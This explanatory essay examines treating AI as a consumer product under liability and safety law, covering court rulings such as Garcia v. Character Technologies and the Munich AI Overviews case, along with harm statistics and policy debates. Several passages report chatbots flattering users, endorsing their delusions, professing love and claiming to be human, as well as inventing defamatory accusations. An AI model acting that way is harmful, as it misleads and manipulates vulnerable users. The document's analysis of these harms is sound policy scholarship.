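# Regulating AI as a consumer product: the case for it, the criticisms, and what can be kept

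## What it means to treat AI as a product

Two bodies of law govern goods sold to the public. Product safety law sets the conditions goods must meet to go on sale and stay on sale. Product liability law requires manufacturers and sellers to pay for injuries their defective goods cause. Some legal scholars, legislators and consumer advocates want to apply both to chatbots, image generators and AI agents, and to the AI models underneath them. The product framing is their choice to present and regulate AI as a product rather than as a service, speech, a person or a hazardous activity. It is attractive because the courts and agencies to apply these laws already exist. The main limitation is that judges and legislators designed the laws for cases where a person uses a thing and gets hurt.

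### The law of an ordinary product

A company designs a phone charger, has it made and sells it, probably through a shop. To sell it in the European Union, the company must first complete a conformity assessment, a check that the charger meets the legal requirements. Makers of most simple goods may do this check themselves. Once the charger is on the market, a safety agency watches for trouble. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission does this for most household goods. It helps set standards, collects injury reports, and can seek a recall when the reports point to a dangerous model. A recall means withdrawing, repairing or replacing products already sold. If the charger catches fire and burns the owner's kitchen, the owner can also sue for compensation.

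The agency steps in earlier for riskier goods. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Catherine Sharkey (2024) uses medicines to show how the two bodies of law work together. The Food and Drug Administration reviews trial evidence before it approves a drug, but some dangers emerge only when a larger and more varied population takes it. The threat of lawsuits pushes the manufacturer to keep looking for those dangers. Its findings go back to the agency, which can then tighten its requirements.

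The owner of the charger can win in court only by proving a defect, and American law recognises three kinds. A charger has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, for example if a worker soldered one joint badly and that unit burned. It has a design defect if the blueprint itself is flawed, for example if every unit lacks a cut-off that stops the current when the charger overheats. The third kind is failure to warn, which applies if the charger is safe on a table but dangerous under a pillow and the company never told anyone.

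Courts have two tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The charger fails this test because nobody expects a charger to catch fire overnight. The test is harder to apply to complicated products, because users have no settled idea of how safe such products should be. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if the benefits of a safer alternative would have outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose the cut-off would add 50 cents to the cost of each of a million chargers and would prevent twenty fires that each cause $50,000 in damage. The company saved $500,000 by leaving it out and caused $1 million in damage, so the design is defective. At $2 a charger, the cut-off would cost more than the damage it prevented, so the design would pass. It might also pass if the cut-off made charging extremely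 slow. According to Sharkey, a majority of American courts now use some form of the risk-utility test for design claims, but few have adopted the most demanding version, which always requires the injured person to produce a reasonable alternative design.

The law also distinguishes negligence from strict liability. If a charger causes a fire, an owner suing for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, for example by skipping an inspection. Under strict liability, the owner has to prove only that the charger was defective and that the defect caused the fire, and the company pays even if it took reasonable care. Courts gave several reasons for strict liability in the mid-twentieth century, as mass production spread. The manufacturer was in the best position to test for faults, it could spread the losses through insurance or prices, and someone injured by an exploding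 soda bottle had little hope of proving what went wrong on the assembly line.

That reasoning best fits manufacturing defects, such as the badly soldered joint. The risk-utility test for design defects is, in Sharkey's phrase, "negligence-inflected", because a court that compares a design with a safer alternative comes close to asking whether the company chose sensibly. Courts also judge warnings by whether they were reasonable. Most complaints about AI concern design or warnings, so treating AI as a product would impose a less strict standard than the term "strict liability" suggests.

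### Why software fell outside it

For decades American courts mostly kept software out of product liability, partly because it is intangible. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential but nonbinding summary of American case law, defines a product as tangible personal property, and Berbari and Laws's *From Code to Courtroom* cites statutes in Ohio and Tennessee with similar wording. Courts therefore treated websites and apps as services, as a federal court in New York did with Amazon's website in 2018 and one in California did with Airbnb's in 2022. People who sell services are generally liable only for negligence or intentional wrongs, because judges did not want doctors, architects or accountants to be strictly liable for honest advice that turned out badly.

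Judges were also reluctant to impose strict liability for ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, readers of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* sued the publisher after they became severely ill from eating mushrooms they had picked using the book. The federal appeals court dismissed their product liability claims. Earlier cases had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the court accepted that a chart resembles a physical tool. But it considered the mushroom guide to be more like a book about how to use a chart, which is "pure thought and expression". Sharkey notes that an AI system has since misidentified a poisonous mushroom and put someone in hospital. It is unclear whether the system's answer was more like the chart or the book.

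The line between products and services has never been entirely clear. The *Restatement* treats mass-market software as a good and custom software as a service, so the public version of ChatGPT looks like a product, while an agent that a developer has tuned on one law firm's files looks more like a service. The law has recently moved further toward treating software as a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, and the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive explicitly names software as a product.

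A person injured by an AI system can bring a product liability claim only if the system counts as a product. Otherwise, they must rely on negligence, contract or some other branch of law. A product liability claim can focus more on the system itself and less on what happened inside the company, which outsiders find hard to prove. It can also reach suppliers of components. Sharkey argues that the developer of a general AI model may therefore be liable for a defect in someone else's application, even if the user has dealt only with the deployer, the company that puts the model to use.

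### The other labels

Software companies have benefited most from the label "service", which usually requires the claimant to prove carelessness. The label "protected speech" would help them more, because a legislature can remove the service defence by declaring software a product, but no statute can override the First Amendment to the US Constitution. If a chatbot's output has full constitutional protection, damages awards and safety rules aimed at that output are in doubt. Older case law offers some support for treating software as speech. In 2000, a federal court in Kentucky rejected product claims over video games, reasoning that "intangible thoughts, ideas, and expressive content are not 'products.'"

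A court can accept that AI output is speech and still hold the company responsible by treating it as the company's own statement. This approach helps people the system has defamed, including those who have never used it. A Delaware judge allowed such a claim to proceed in July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. Judge Meghan Adams wrote of "a new frontier for defamation law" but decided this first stage on ordinary defamation precedents.

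Treating the AI as an agent of the company, much like an employee, mainly helps customers. Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to honour. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements, as it would have for statements on the airline's website. The deployer initially bears the cost in such cases, so a developer that only supplied the model may be content with this label.

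Delaware officials have proposed a new kind of company that an AI agent could run, an idea similar to Air Canada's argument, which sounded far-fetched in 2024. Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*, reports that the company could sign contracts, own property and be sued within a supervised trial. The plan was still under consideration in November, when Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, explained how it would work. The company would be the legal person, and the model would manage it. Founders and investors stand to gain, because limited liability normally protects them from a company's debts. An injured person could sue the company, but if it owned little it would be judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay what a court awarded.

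Developers have most reason to fear the label "abnormally dangerous activity". American courts apply it to work such as blasting with explosives, where serious danger remains even when everybody takes care. Liability is strict, and the claimant does not have to identify a defect. This is a large advantage for someone hurt by an AI system, since neither side may be able to say which part of a model was wrong or what a safer design would have looked like. Bystanders benefit as much as customers. But it is difficult to persuade a court that building or running an AI model belongs in the same class as blasting.

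### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The best recent example of a claim that succeeded without the AI being classed as a product comes from Germany. In January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, an AI-generated summary above the links, began with "yes" and described subscription traps, unanswered letters and frequent changes of name. Its main source was a law firm's warning about a different business. The publisher complained by letter and email, then through Google's online form. A search in February still produced much the same text.

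In a judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), the Munich regional court ordered Google to stop making most of these claims about the publisher and one of its companies, or face fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order was an interim injunction and involved no damages.

Under German law, search engines don't have to check every page they link to, and ordinarily have to act only once somebody points out an obvious violation. This is because the internet would be unusable without search engines, and they have no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Google's AI overview. People could find their way around the web without it, and Google could have compared it with the sources. The overview was in Google's own words and structure, and it contained accusations that none of the linked pages made. The judges held that because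 Google had introduced the AI and controlled the algorithms, it was liable for the result as the direct source of the harm, whether or not it was at fault.

Google replied that users can follow the links and know better than to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed and compared the overview to a newspaper headline. A newspaper is liable for a headline that readers can understand by itself, even if the article would correct it. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its point if everyone had to check it. They gave little weight to free expression because an algorithm had produced the opinion and nobody at Google held it. Perhaps their strongest reason was a practical one. The publisher could not have sued the linked websites, which had never made the accusations, so nobody would have been responsible if Google was not.

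The ruling's reach is less certain than the headlines suggested. The judges left open whether a duty to check arises only after a complaint, because the publisher had complained more than once. Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal. Other German courts are moving the same way as Munich, though. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) lists related decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, the last of which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. In September a court in Aachen followed Munich in a case where Google's AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor. Pfitzer's *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (2026) quotes the Aachen court as saying that Google would have learned the claims were false if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI.

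The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, welcomed the Munich ruling and drew a broader rule from it. He starts from the old distinction between carriers, such as phone companies, which are not liable for what passes over their lines, and publishers, such as newspapers, which are liable for what they print. Internet companies have long claimed to be whichever suited them, and in the United States Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from liability for other people's words. An AI summary rewrites those words, so in Schneier's view the company offering it acts as a publisher. He would also treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, he argues, a business could save on salaries and escape responsibility for mistakes by replacing its writers, lawyers or doctors with software.

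He also estimates that Google could be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10 percent and five trillion searches a year. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the figure is better read as an upper bound. Even a small fraction of it would be far too many to address with individual injunctions.

None of this required deciding whether an AI Overview is a product. Product liability might not have helped the publisher anyway. It typically covers physical injury and property damage, and Ifeoma Ajunwa, reviewing Sharkey's work for the law journal Jotwell in 2025, doubts that it would compensate harm to reputation. But the Munich route is also narrow, because it depends on an unlawful statement about an identifiable person or firm. If a chatbot draws a teenager into an unhealthy attachment, the teenager may have no such statement to complain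 of and would do better with a claim about the chatbot's design.

### A choice of laws and allies

Calling AI a product is partly a strategic choice. A California state court refused to call social media platforms products, while a federal court in the same state examined the same platforms feature by feature and found that several features could qualify. Sharkey is open about choosing the label for its consequences. She thinks judges should ask whether the reasons for product liability apply, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm, rather than whether software is tangible.

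Some of those consequences are political. Calling AI a product brings in state liability statutes and consumer safety agencies, and it attracts people with no particular interest in AI, such as injury lawyers and parents' groups. It has also drawn support from politicians in both parties. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the AI LEAD Act, a bill by the Democratic senator Dick Durbin and the Republican senator Josh Hawley that would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

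The debate has more than two sides. Advocates of the product framing, such as Sharkey, want to extend existing liability and safety law to AI. Opponents in the technology industry prefer to leave liability law as it is. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as "normal technology", a general-purpose technology like electricity that people can and should keep under control. This is a view about what AI is, and people can hold it without supporting product liability. Critics concerned with societal harm want to protect shared interests, such as trust and democracy, where the harm is more than the sum of individual injuries. Those most worried about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or comparable damage, want developer-level rules, which would place duties on the companies that build the most capable models, regardless of what they sell or whether they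 have sold it yet.

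## The arguments for regulating AI as a product

Supporters of the product framing make four main claims: AI is already hurting consumers in ways that people can see and trace to a product, the law for dealing with this harm exists, liability puts the cost on whoever can best prevent the harm, and the idea is easy to explain to voters and to politicians of either party. The first claim has the most data behind it, but the data show less than campaigners often suggest.

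### Counting the harm

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of planning or intending suicide. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent show signs of unusual emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15 percent was about 1.2 million people.

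To get these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what worrying conversations look like, had outside clinicians check them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. Rare events are hard to count this way. Suppose 500 people in every million are planning suicide, and a detector finds 450 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It would flag about 1,450 people, nearly three times the true number. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and warns that its estimates may change substantially.

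Even a perfect count would include everyone in distress who used ChatGPT, whether or not ChatGPT contributed to it. Some people open a chatbot because they are already suicidal, and it may then help them, make things worse or make no difference. To find out which, researchers would have to follow users over time or compare them with similar people who didn't use chatbots, and OpenAI's estimates involve neither.

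Newer figures have the same limitation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. It found severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality in 0.076 percent of them, for example because Claude had endorsed an elaborate story of persecution. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. The researchers, two of whom worked at Anthropic, wrote of "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what someone went on to believe or do. Their rates are per conversation and OpenAI's are per weekly user, so the two can't be compared directly.

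*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of alleged harm that a support group collected through its website. About half came from the people affected and the rest from relatives, partners and friends. Clinicians found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Nearly a third of the people had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. Nobody verified the accounts, and people whom chatbots had helped had no reason to write in. Morrin and colleagues therefore treat the reports as an early warning, and say the reports don't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

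Where reports of these cases gave a date, the trouble had usually begun in the middle of 2025. That April, OpenAI had admitted that an update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and ChatGPT had gained the ability to remember earlier chats. These changes may have contributed, but more people were using chatbots by then, which could also explain the timing.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of people who reported harm. In every participant's logs, the chatbot professed romantic love or strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities. Conversations with such messages were twice as long as those without. The messages may have kept people talking, or longer conversations may have given the chatbot more chances to send them.

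The most useful evidence for a design-defect claim may be a comparison between two versions of the same product, and OpenAI has also published some of that. Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 responses found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesirable ones from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test using difficult mental health conversations, the new version followed OpenAI's guidelines 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the version released two months earlier. Under the risk-utility test, a claimant could cite such results as a sign that a safer design was feasible. But these are OpenAI's own results, measured against its own guidelines, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Better answers in a test also don't prove that fewer people were hurt.

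Outsiders have also begun running tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses real conversations to compare models and test fixes. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after the product failed in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

Even when the harms are visible, they may be hard to attribute to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, contrasts transport with social media. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the accident to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. After years of research on social media, experts still disagree about how much harm it does. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media. Chatbots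 seem to fall in between. A transcript shows exactly what the chatbot wrote to someone who later died, which is better evidence than a social media feed usually provides, but it doesn't establish what would have happened if the person had never used the chatbot.

### How far existing law reaches

History supports the second claim. In the nineteenth century, someone injured by a defective product could normally sue only the seller they had a contract with. In 1916, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court let a man sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed, even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that precedents from the days of stagecoaches did not fit modern travel. Sharkey sees AI as the next stage in this legal history.

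*Untangling AI Liability* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026) argues that courts can handle many AI cases with established principles or small changes to them. It also argues that a court often doesn't need to know why an AI model produced a particular answer, in response to the common objection that nobody can know this because the model is a black box. A court can decide whether the company behaved reasonably or whether the design was defective without a full account of the model's inner workings.

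Other supporters of the product framing are less confident in the courts. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for its criticism of social media, wants legislation because it expects judges to settle the uncertainties slowly, case by case. The lawyer Jim Dempsey, whom Sharkey quotes, similarly complained that in lawsuits over insecure software, judges would define the required standard of care incrementally and often inconsistently, over many years.

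The history of the car supports this worry. Almost 50 years passed between *MacPherson* and the 1965 *Restatement*, which endorsed strict liability for defective products. The legal principles for dealing with AI exist, but AI companies replace their models far faster than courts decide cases. By the time a court rules on one version, its users may have moved on to several others.

### Who should pay

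The third claim, which comes from the economic analysis of law, is that if several parties could have prevented an accident, the law should make the one who could have prevented it most cheaply pay for the harm. Lawyers call this party the "cheapest cost avoider".

Suppose 1,000 businesses build services on the same AI model. The developer could add a safeguard for $1 million, while the businesses would have to spend $5,000 each, or $5 million in total, to add their own. Liability should then fall on the developer, which can prevent the harm for less. But if the danger arises only because one hospital has connected the model to its system for ordering drugs, liability should fall on the hospital. It could fix the problem for $5,000, whereas the developer would have to foresee every unusual use of its model.

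The principle doesn't settle who should pay. *A Products Liability Framework for AI* (Sharkey, 2024) uses as its main illustration a 2019 Supreme Court case about turbines and other equipment that needed asbestos parts. The majority and the dissent both looked for the party best able to warn the workers. Six justices chose the equipment manufacturers, and three chose the companies that made the asbestos parts. Sharkey takes the case as proof that courts have a workable method for complicated products, but the split also shows that judges can apply the method and reach opposite results. With AI there are more candidates, since Sharkey would also consider whether the user could have prevented the harm.

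The Center for Humane Technology's *A Framework for Incentivizing Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development and Use*, released in 2024, puts liability mainly on developers. The Center argues that developers know the most about how their systems work and tend not to tell the businesses that deploy those systems enough about the risks.

This framework is close to negligence, although it uses the language of products. A developer would have to take reasonable care over design and warnings, and to respond with updates, recalls or further warnings if a danger emerged after release. An injured person would have to prove that the product was unreasonably unsafe and that this caused the harm. The court would judge the design by a form of the risk-utility test.

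Developers would also have to publish an "AI Data Sheet", modelled on the safety sheets that accompany hazardous chemicals. It would describe the system's intended uses, training data, known risks and safety test results. A company that published the sheet, tested its system to a federal standard and reduced the risks it found would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless a claimant proved otherwise. The presumption would give companies a reason to test and disclose, but it would put the heavier burden on the claimant, who would have less information than the company even with the data sheet.

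The framework covers only "inherently dangerous" AI, meaning either the most capable general models or systems put to certain high-risk uses, such as hiring, lending and running critical infrastructure. Its definition of the most capable models comes from a 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. Companion chatbots are not among the listed uses, so a companion app built on a small model might fall outside the framework, even though such apps have drawn some of the most widely reported complaints.

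### Lawsuits as a source of information

Sharkey's most distinctive argument is that liability would bring out information about the safety of AI, as it does with medicines. Regulators don't yet know enough about AI to write good rules for it, and the companies may not either. Sharkey quotes Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as saying that the leading developers wanted regulation but had no good suggestions for how to do it. Until regulators know more, lawsuits can provide the information they would need to write general rules.

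Her historical example is fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into rock to release oil and gas. At first nobody knew how much it would damage groundwater or people's health. Strict rules at that stage might have blocked a useful technology or locked in the wrong precautions. Because people harmed by fracking could sue, companies still had a reason to investigate and reduce the risks.

Sharkey does not want regulators to wait long, though. The FDA took years to decide that it should regulate the genetic tests 23andMe sold directly to the public, and did not order the company to stop marketing them until 2013. By then 23andMe had built a large private database of genetic information, which gave it an advantage over newcomers. Sharkey fears that AI companies could gain a similar advantage from their data.

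She also wants lawsuits to continue after regulation arrives. In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that full FDA approval of a medical device preempts, or blocks, most product claims under state law. She proposes an exception, explained in The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability*, that would let a lawsuit proceed if it raised a risk the agency had not considered when it approved the device. A company that kept quiet about new dangers would then lose some of its protection.

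This argument depends on lawsuits producing information that other people can use. Many cases end in confidential settlements, and a company's terms of service may require private arbitration. Liability can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, because its internal study may become the claimant's strongest evidence. In an article on AI liability for the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan includes such perverse incentives among the problems negligence law has to deal with.

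There is some sign of the effect Sharkey describes. OpenAI published its estimates two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. The timing does not prove that the lawsuit prompted the disclosure, but companies do seem to take product liability seriously. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Google's lawyer said she was worried about product liability claims, not defamation.

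### Does liability make products safer?

These arguments assume that the threat of lawsuits changes how companies design products. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell questioned that assumption in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that makers of widely sold products already have good reasons to make them safe, because news of injuries drives customers away and regulators set minimum standards. Many victims also have insurance that covers their losses. Lawsuits may add little to this, and Polinsky and Shavell estimated their legal and administrative costs at about a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim. They also reviewed research on small aircraft, cars and a childhood vaccine, and found no convincing evidence that liability had made accidents less frequent.

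John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. They argued that the evidence was too weak to support such a broad conclusion and that Polinsky and Shavell expected too much of markets and regulators. They also objected to treating product liability only as a way to reduce accidents. In their view, it lets injured people hold a company to account for wronging them. Anyone who values that will not see the legal costs simply as waste.

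The argument about markets looks especially weak for chatbots. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with Claude that had moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If customers like being flattered, a company may lose business by making its chatbot more honest. Safety standards for chatbots are also far less developed than those for cars or aircraft. So even a reader who accepts Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning has reason to think AI is an exception.

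*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, studies the opposite danger, that liability stops useful products from being developed. Around 1990, Vitek went bankrupt after its jaw implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the plastic and could afford to pay. DuPont won most of the cases, but they cost far more than it earned from selling plastic for implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

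Galasso and Luo compared the number of new patents for implants with the number for other medical devices, before and after the lawsuits. Implant patents fell by roughly a third relative to the others. They found no significant fall in patents for the plastics themselves. The lawsuits against suppliers therefore mainly reduced innovation among the suppliers' customers.

A developer that sells access to a general AI model is in some ways like DuPont. If a small therapy app could expose it to large claims, the developer might refuse to serve therapy apps. But the developer can do more about the risk than DuPont could, because it shapes much of what its model will say to a patient, while DuPont had little influence over the design of a jaw implant. The study counted patents, not injuries, so it cannot show whether patients were better or worse off without the missing implants.

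Liability does not always have this effect. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product innovation, and very high costs with less. For AI, then, the size of likely awards and who is sued may matter more than whether a model legally counts as a product. The research supports a limited version of the third claim. Liability can change what companies do, but the evidence that it makes products safer is weaker than supporters of liability usually admit.

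### Normal technology and the developer's duty

Narayanan and Kapoor share some of these concerns but reach a different conclusion. They expect AI's risks to arise mainly when people and organisations use it, and think regulators are right to focus more on use than on development. They make exceptions for measures such as transparency requirements for developers.

They also want the main defences against misuse to be downstream of the model, where an attack would do its damage. Their example is a criminal who uses AI to write a fraudulent email. The model cannot distinguish the request from ordinary marketing, because the criminal's plan isn't in the request. Training the model to refuse such requests would block honest users and barely slow a determined criminal. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

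Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to catastrophic risks, for which they recommend resilience through early-warning systems, reporting of harmful incidents, whistleblower protection and stronger democratic institutions. More cautiously, they would encourage competition and openly released models. They reject nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They think such controls are impossible to enforce for long and would leave society dependent on a few companies whose failures could affect everyone. Concentrating power could also worsen the systemic risks that worry them most, such as inequality and the erosion of trust.

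They write that liability suits AI better than trying to assess every risk in advance, but that the causes of harm are often uncertain and fear of lawsuits could slow useful development. They also think clear legal rules can help a technology spread, as American rules for small drones did in 2016. The Center for Humane Technology makes much the same argument for its framework.

The main disagreement is over the developer's duty. The Center wants to place responsibility on or near the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against making developers responsible for risks that depend on how other people deploy a model, because nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose system. The disagreement is sharper for open models. A company cannot recall the copies people have downloaded or see what they do with them, so a duty to fix dangers that emerge after release would be very hard to meet.

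In the cases that trouble consumer advocates most, though, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI both builds the model behind ChatGPT and offers ChatGPT to the public. It controls the memory, the age checks and the warnings, and its systems can process the whole conversation. None of this is true of the developer whose model helped to write a fraudulent email. People who want to regulate the use of AI can therefore support holding OpenAI liable as the deployer of ChatGPT, while opposing liability for a developer whose model someone else put into a product.

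### The exchange with Derek Thompson

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) praised Narayanan and Kapoor's essay on AI as a normal technology and agreed that AI's economic effects so far looked ordinary. But he asked what would follow if they were wrong and AI began to improve itself. According to the reply that the Knight First Amendment Institute published, Thompson concluded that AI was abnormal because even its developers could not predict its dangerous abilities. This could justify "extraordinary regulations that prevent private companies from selling their products".

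In that reply, Narayanan and Kapoor gave three marks of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of expected harms, rather than harms that have occurred or been demonstrated. It burdens those who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses the normal democratic process, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

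Narayanan and Kapoor then argued that Thompson's approach would have greater drawbacks than it appeared to. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and inspections, even though bombs require enriched uranium, which made the task easier. AI has no such bottleneck, and openly available models are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would need ever tighter controls. They compared this with the American government's attempt to restrict encryption, which would have held back online banking and shopping and was eventually abandoned.

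They expect AI to put poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and admit that the federal government has done little to prepare. Restricting a few companies is also easier than getting many agencies to work together. These problems weaken their case somewhat, because resilience protects people only if someone builds it.

Their three marks are also a useful test of the product framing. None of them applies when a court awards damages for a chatbot's defective design, because the harm has already happened, the company helped to cause it, and the case has gone through the ordinary legal process. The second may apply if a criminal has misused the model. The first applies to FDA-style approval before release, which Sharkey would combine with liability. Thompson has the opposite worry, that an ordinary lawsuit starts only after someone has been hurt, which is too late if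 the first serious failure is a disaster.

### An idea that both parties can support

The last claim is that treating AI as a product has political appeal. Most people already accept that a company should pay when its defective product injures someone, so advocates do not have to explain how a language model works. The Center for Humane Technology's *Policy in Action* says its framework has broad public appeal and matches people's basic sense of fairness. It also quotes Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, who recommended clearer liability for AI companies at a 2024 Senate hearing.

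The Center is not a neutral judge of how popular its framework is, and it cites no poll on it. It says its staff are still building bipartisan support. The bill by Durbin and Hawley is better evidence of such support because it has a sponsor from each party, but two senators are far from a majority. The Future of Life Institute, better known for warning about catastrophic risks, has also proposed a product bill, so the idea appeals to people with quite different fears about AI.

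One reason for this breadth is that "treat AI as a product" can mean several things. The Center for Humane Technology presents liability as a way to avoid "an overly burdensome regulatory regime". Sharkey wants both liability and strict review before release, like the review required for medicines and medical devices. A senator who supports the first version may well vote against the second.

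## How US courts test the claim that a chatbot is defective

American courts have begun to hear the kind of design-defect case that supporters of the product framing have in mind. To win, an injured person or their family must show that the chatbot is a product, that its design was defective (usually because a safer one was available), and that the defect caused the injury. The company can contest each point, and it can also argue that free speech or Section 230 blocks the suit, whatever the facts.

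Most rulings so far come from an early stage, before the two sides exchange evidence. A company can then ask the judge to throw out the suit, arguing that the claimant would have no case even if every allegation were true. Federal courts call this request a motion to dismiss, and California courts call it a demurrer. A claimant who survives it has won only the right to continue, with access to the company's documents and perhaps a trial.

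### The ruling in Garcia

In April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III downloaded Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he came to feel he was in love with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. He became withdrawn, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, along with its two founders and Google.

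Character Technologies argued that product liability did not cover its app because the app was software rather than a tangible good. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that Judge Anne Conway rejected this argument in May 2025 after separating Garcia's complaints about the app's design from those about its content. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the app is a product if the alleged defect lies in its design, but not if it lies in the ideas or expressions within the app. Garcia could therefore bring a product claim over missing age checks, but not over a harmful idea that a character had expressed to her son.

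The distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. The *Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida lists the human mannerisms that Garcia complained of. The characters stutter and write "Uhm", three dots appear while they seem to type, and many of them insist that they are real people. The dots are plainly a design feature, but a chatbot's claim to be human is both a design choice and a statement. Conway did not have to sort the allegations one by one at this stage.

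Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component of the app, much as a firm might supply a car's brakes. The founders had worked at Google on an earlier language model, LaMDA. Conway held that Google would not be liable merely because the app used similar technology, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the app's underlying model was first built at Google, and that the app could not have run without computing services that Google tailored to it. If true, these allegations could make Google liable as a component supplier, and also for aiding and abetting, because its employees had studied the dangers of such models. The ruling gives some support to Sharkey's view that liability can reach the developer behind someone else's application. It also suggests that a developer who only publishes research is probably not liable.

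Conway took Garcia's allegations as true, as judges must on a motion to dismiss. She did not find that the app was defective or that it had caused Sewell's death. The case then settled, so no jury heard it and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Other judges may follow the ruling, but they don't have to.

### Winning without the label

A claimant whose product liability claims fail can still win in negligence. In March 2026, in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users. The court had dismissed the suit's four product liability claims before trial. According to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues that the dismissal was a mistake, the court reasoned that a social media platform is a service because it is intangible, and that neither test for a design defect works because everyone uses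 the platform differently. The court compared social media to a "four-dimensional peg" that did not fit product law, and thought negligence was flexible enough to deal with new technology.

SCOCAblog replies that a platform's content varies but its design features are the same for everyone. A hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. Another California court was more receptive in *Neville v. Snap*, a case about minors who died after buying fentanyl from other Snapchat users. It called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue. The hammer argument is a little weaker for chatbots because a chatbot mainly composes a different answer for each user, although users of the same version all talk to the same underlying model.

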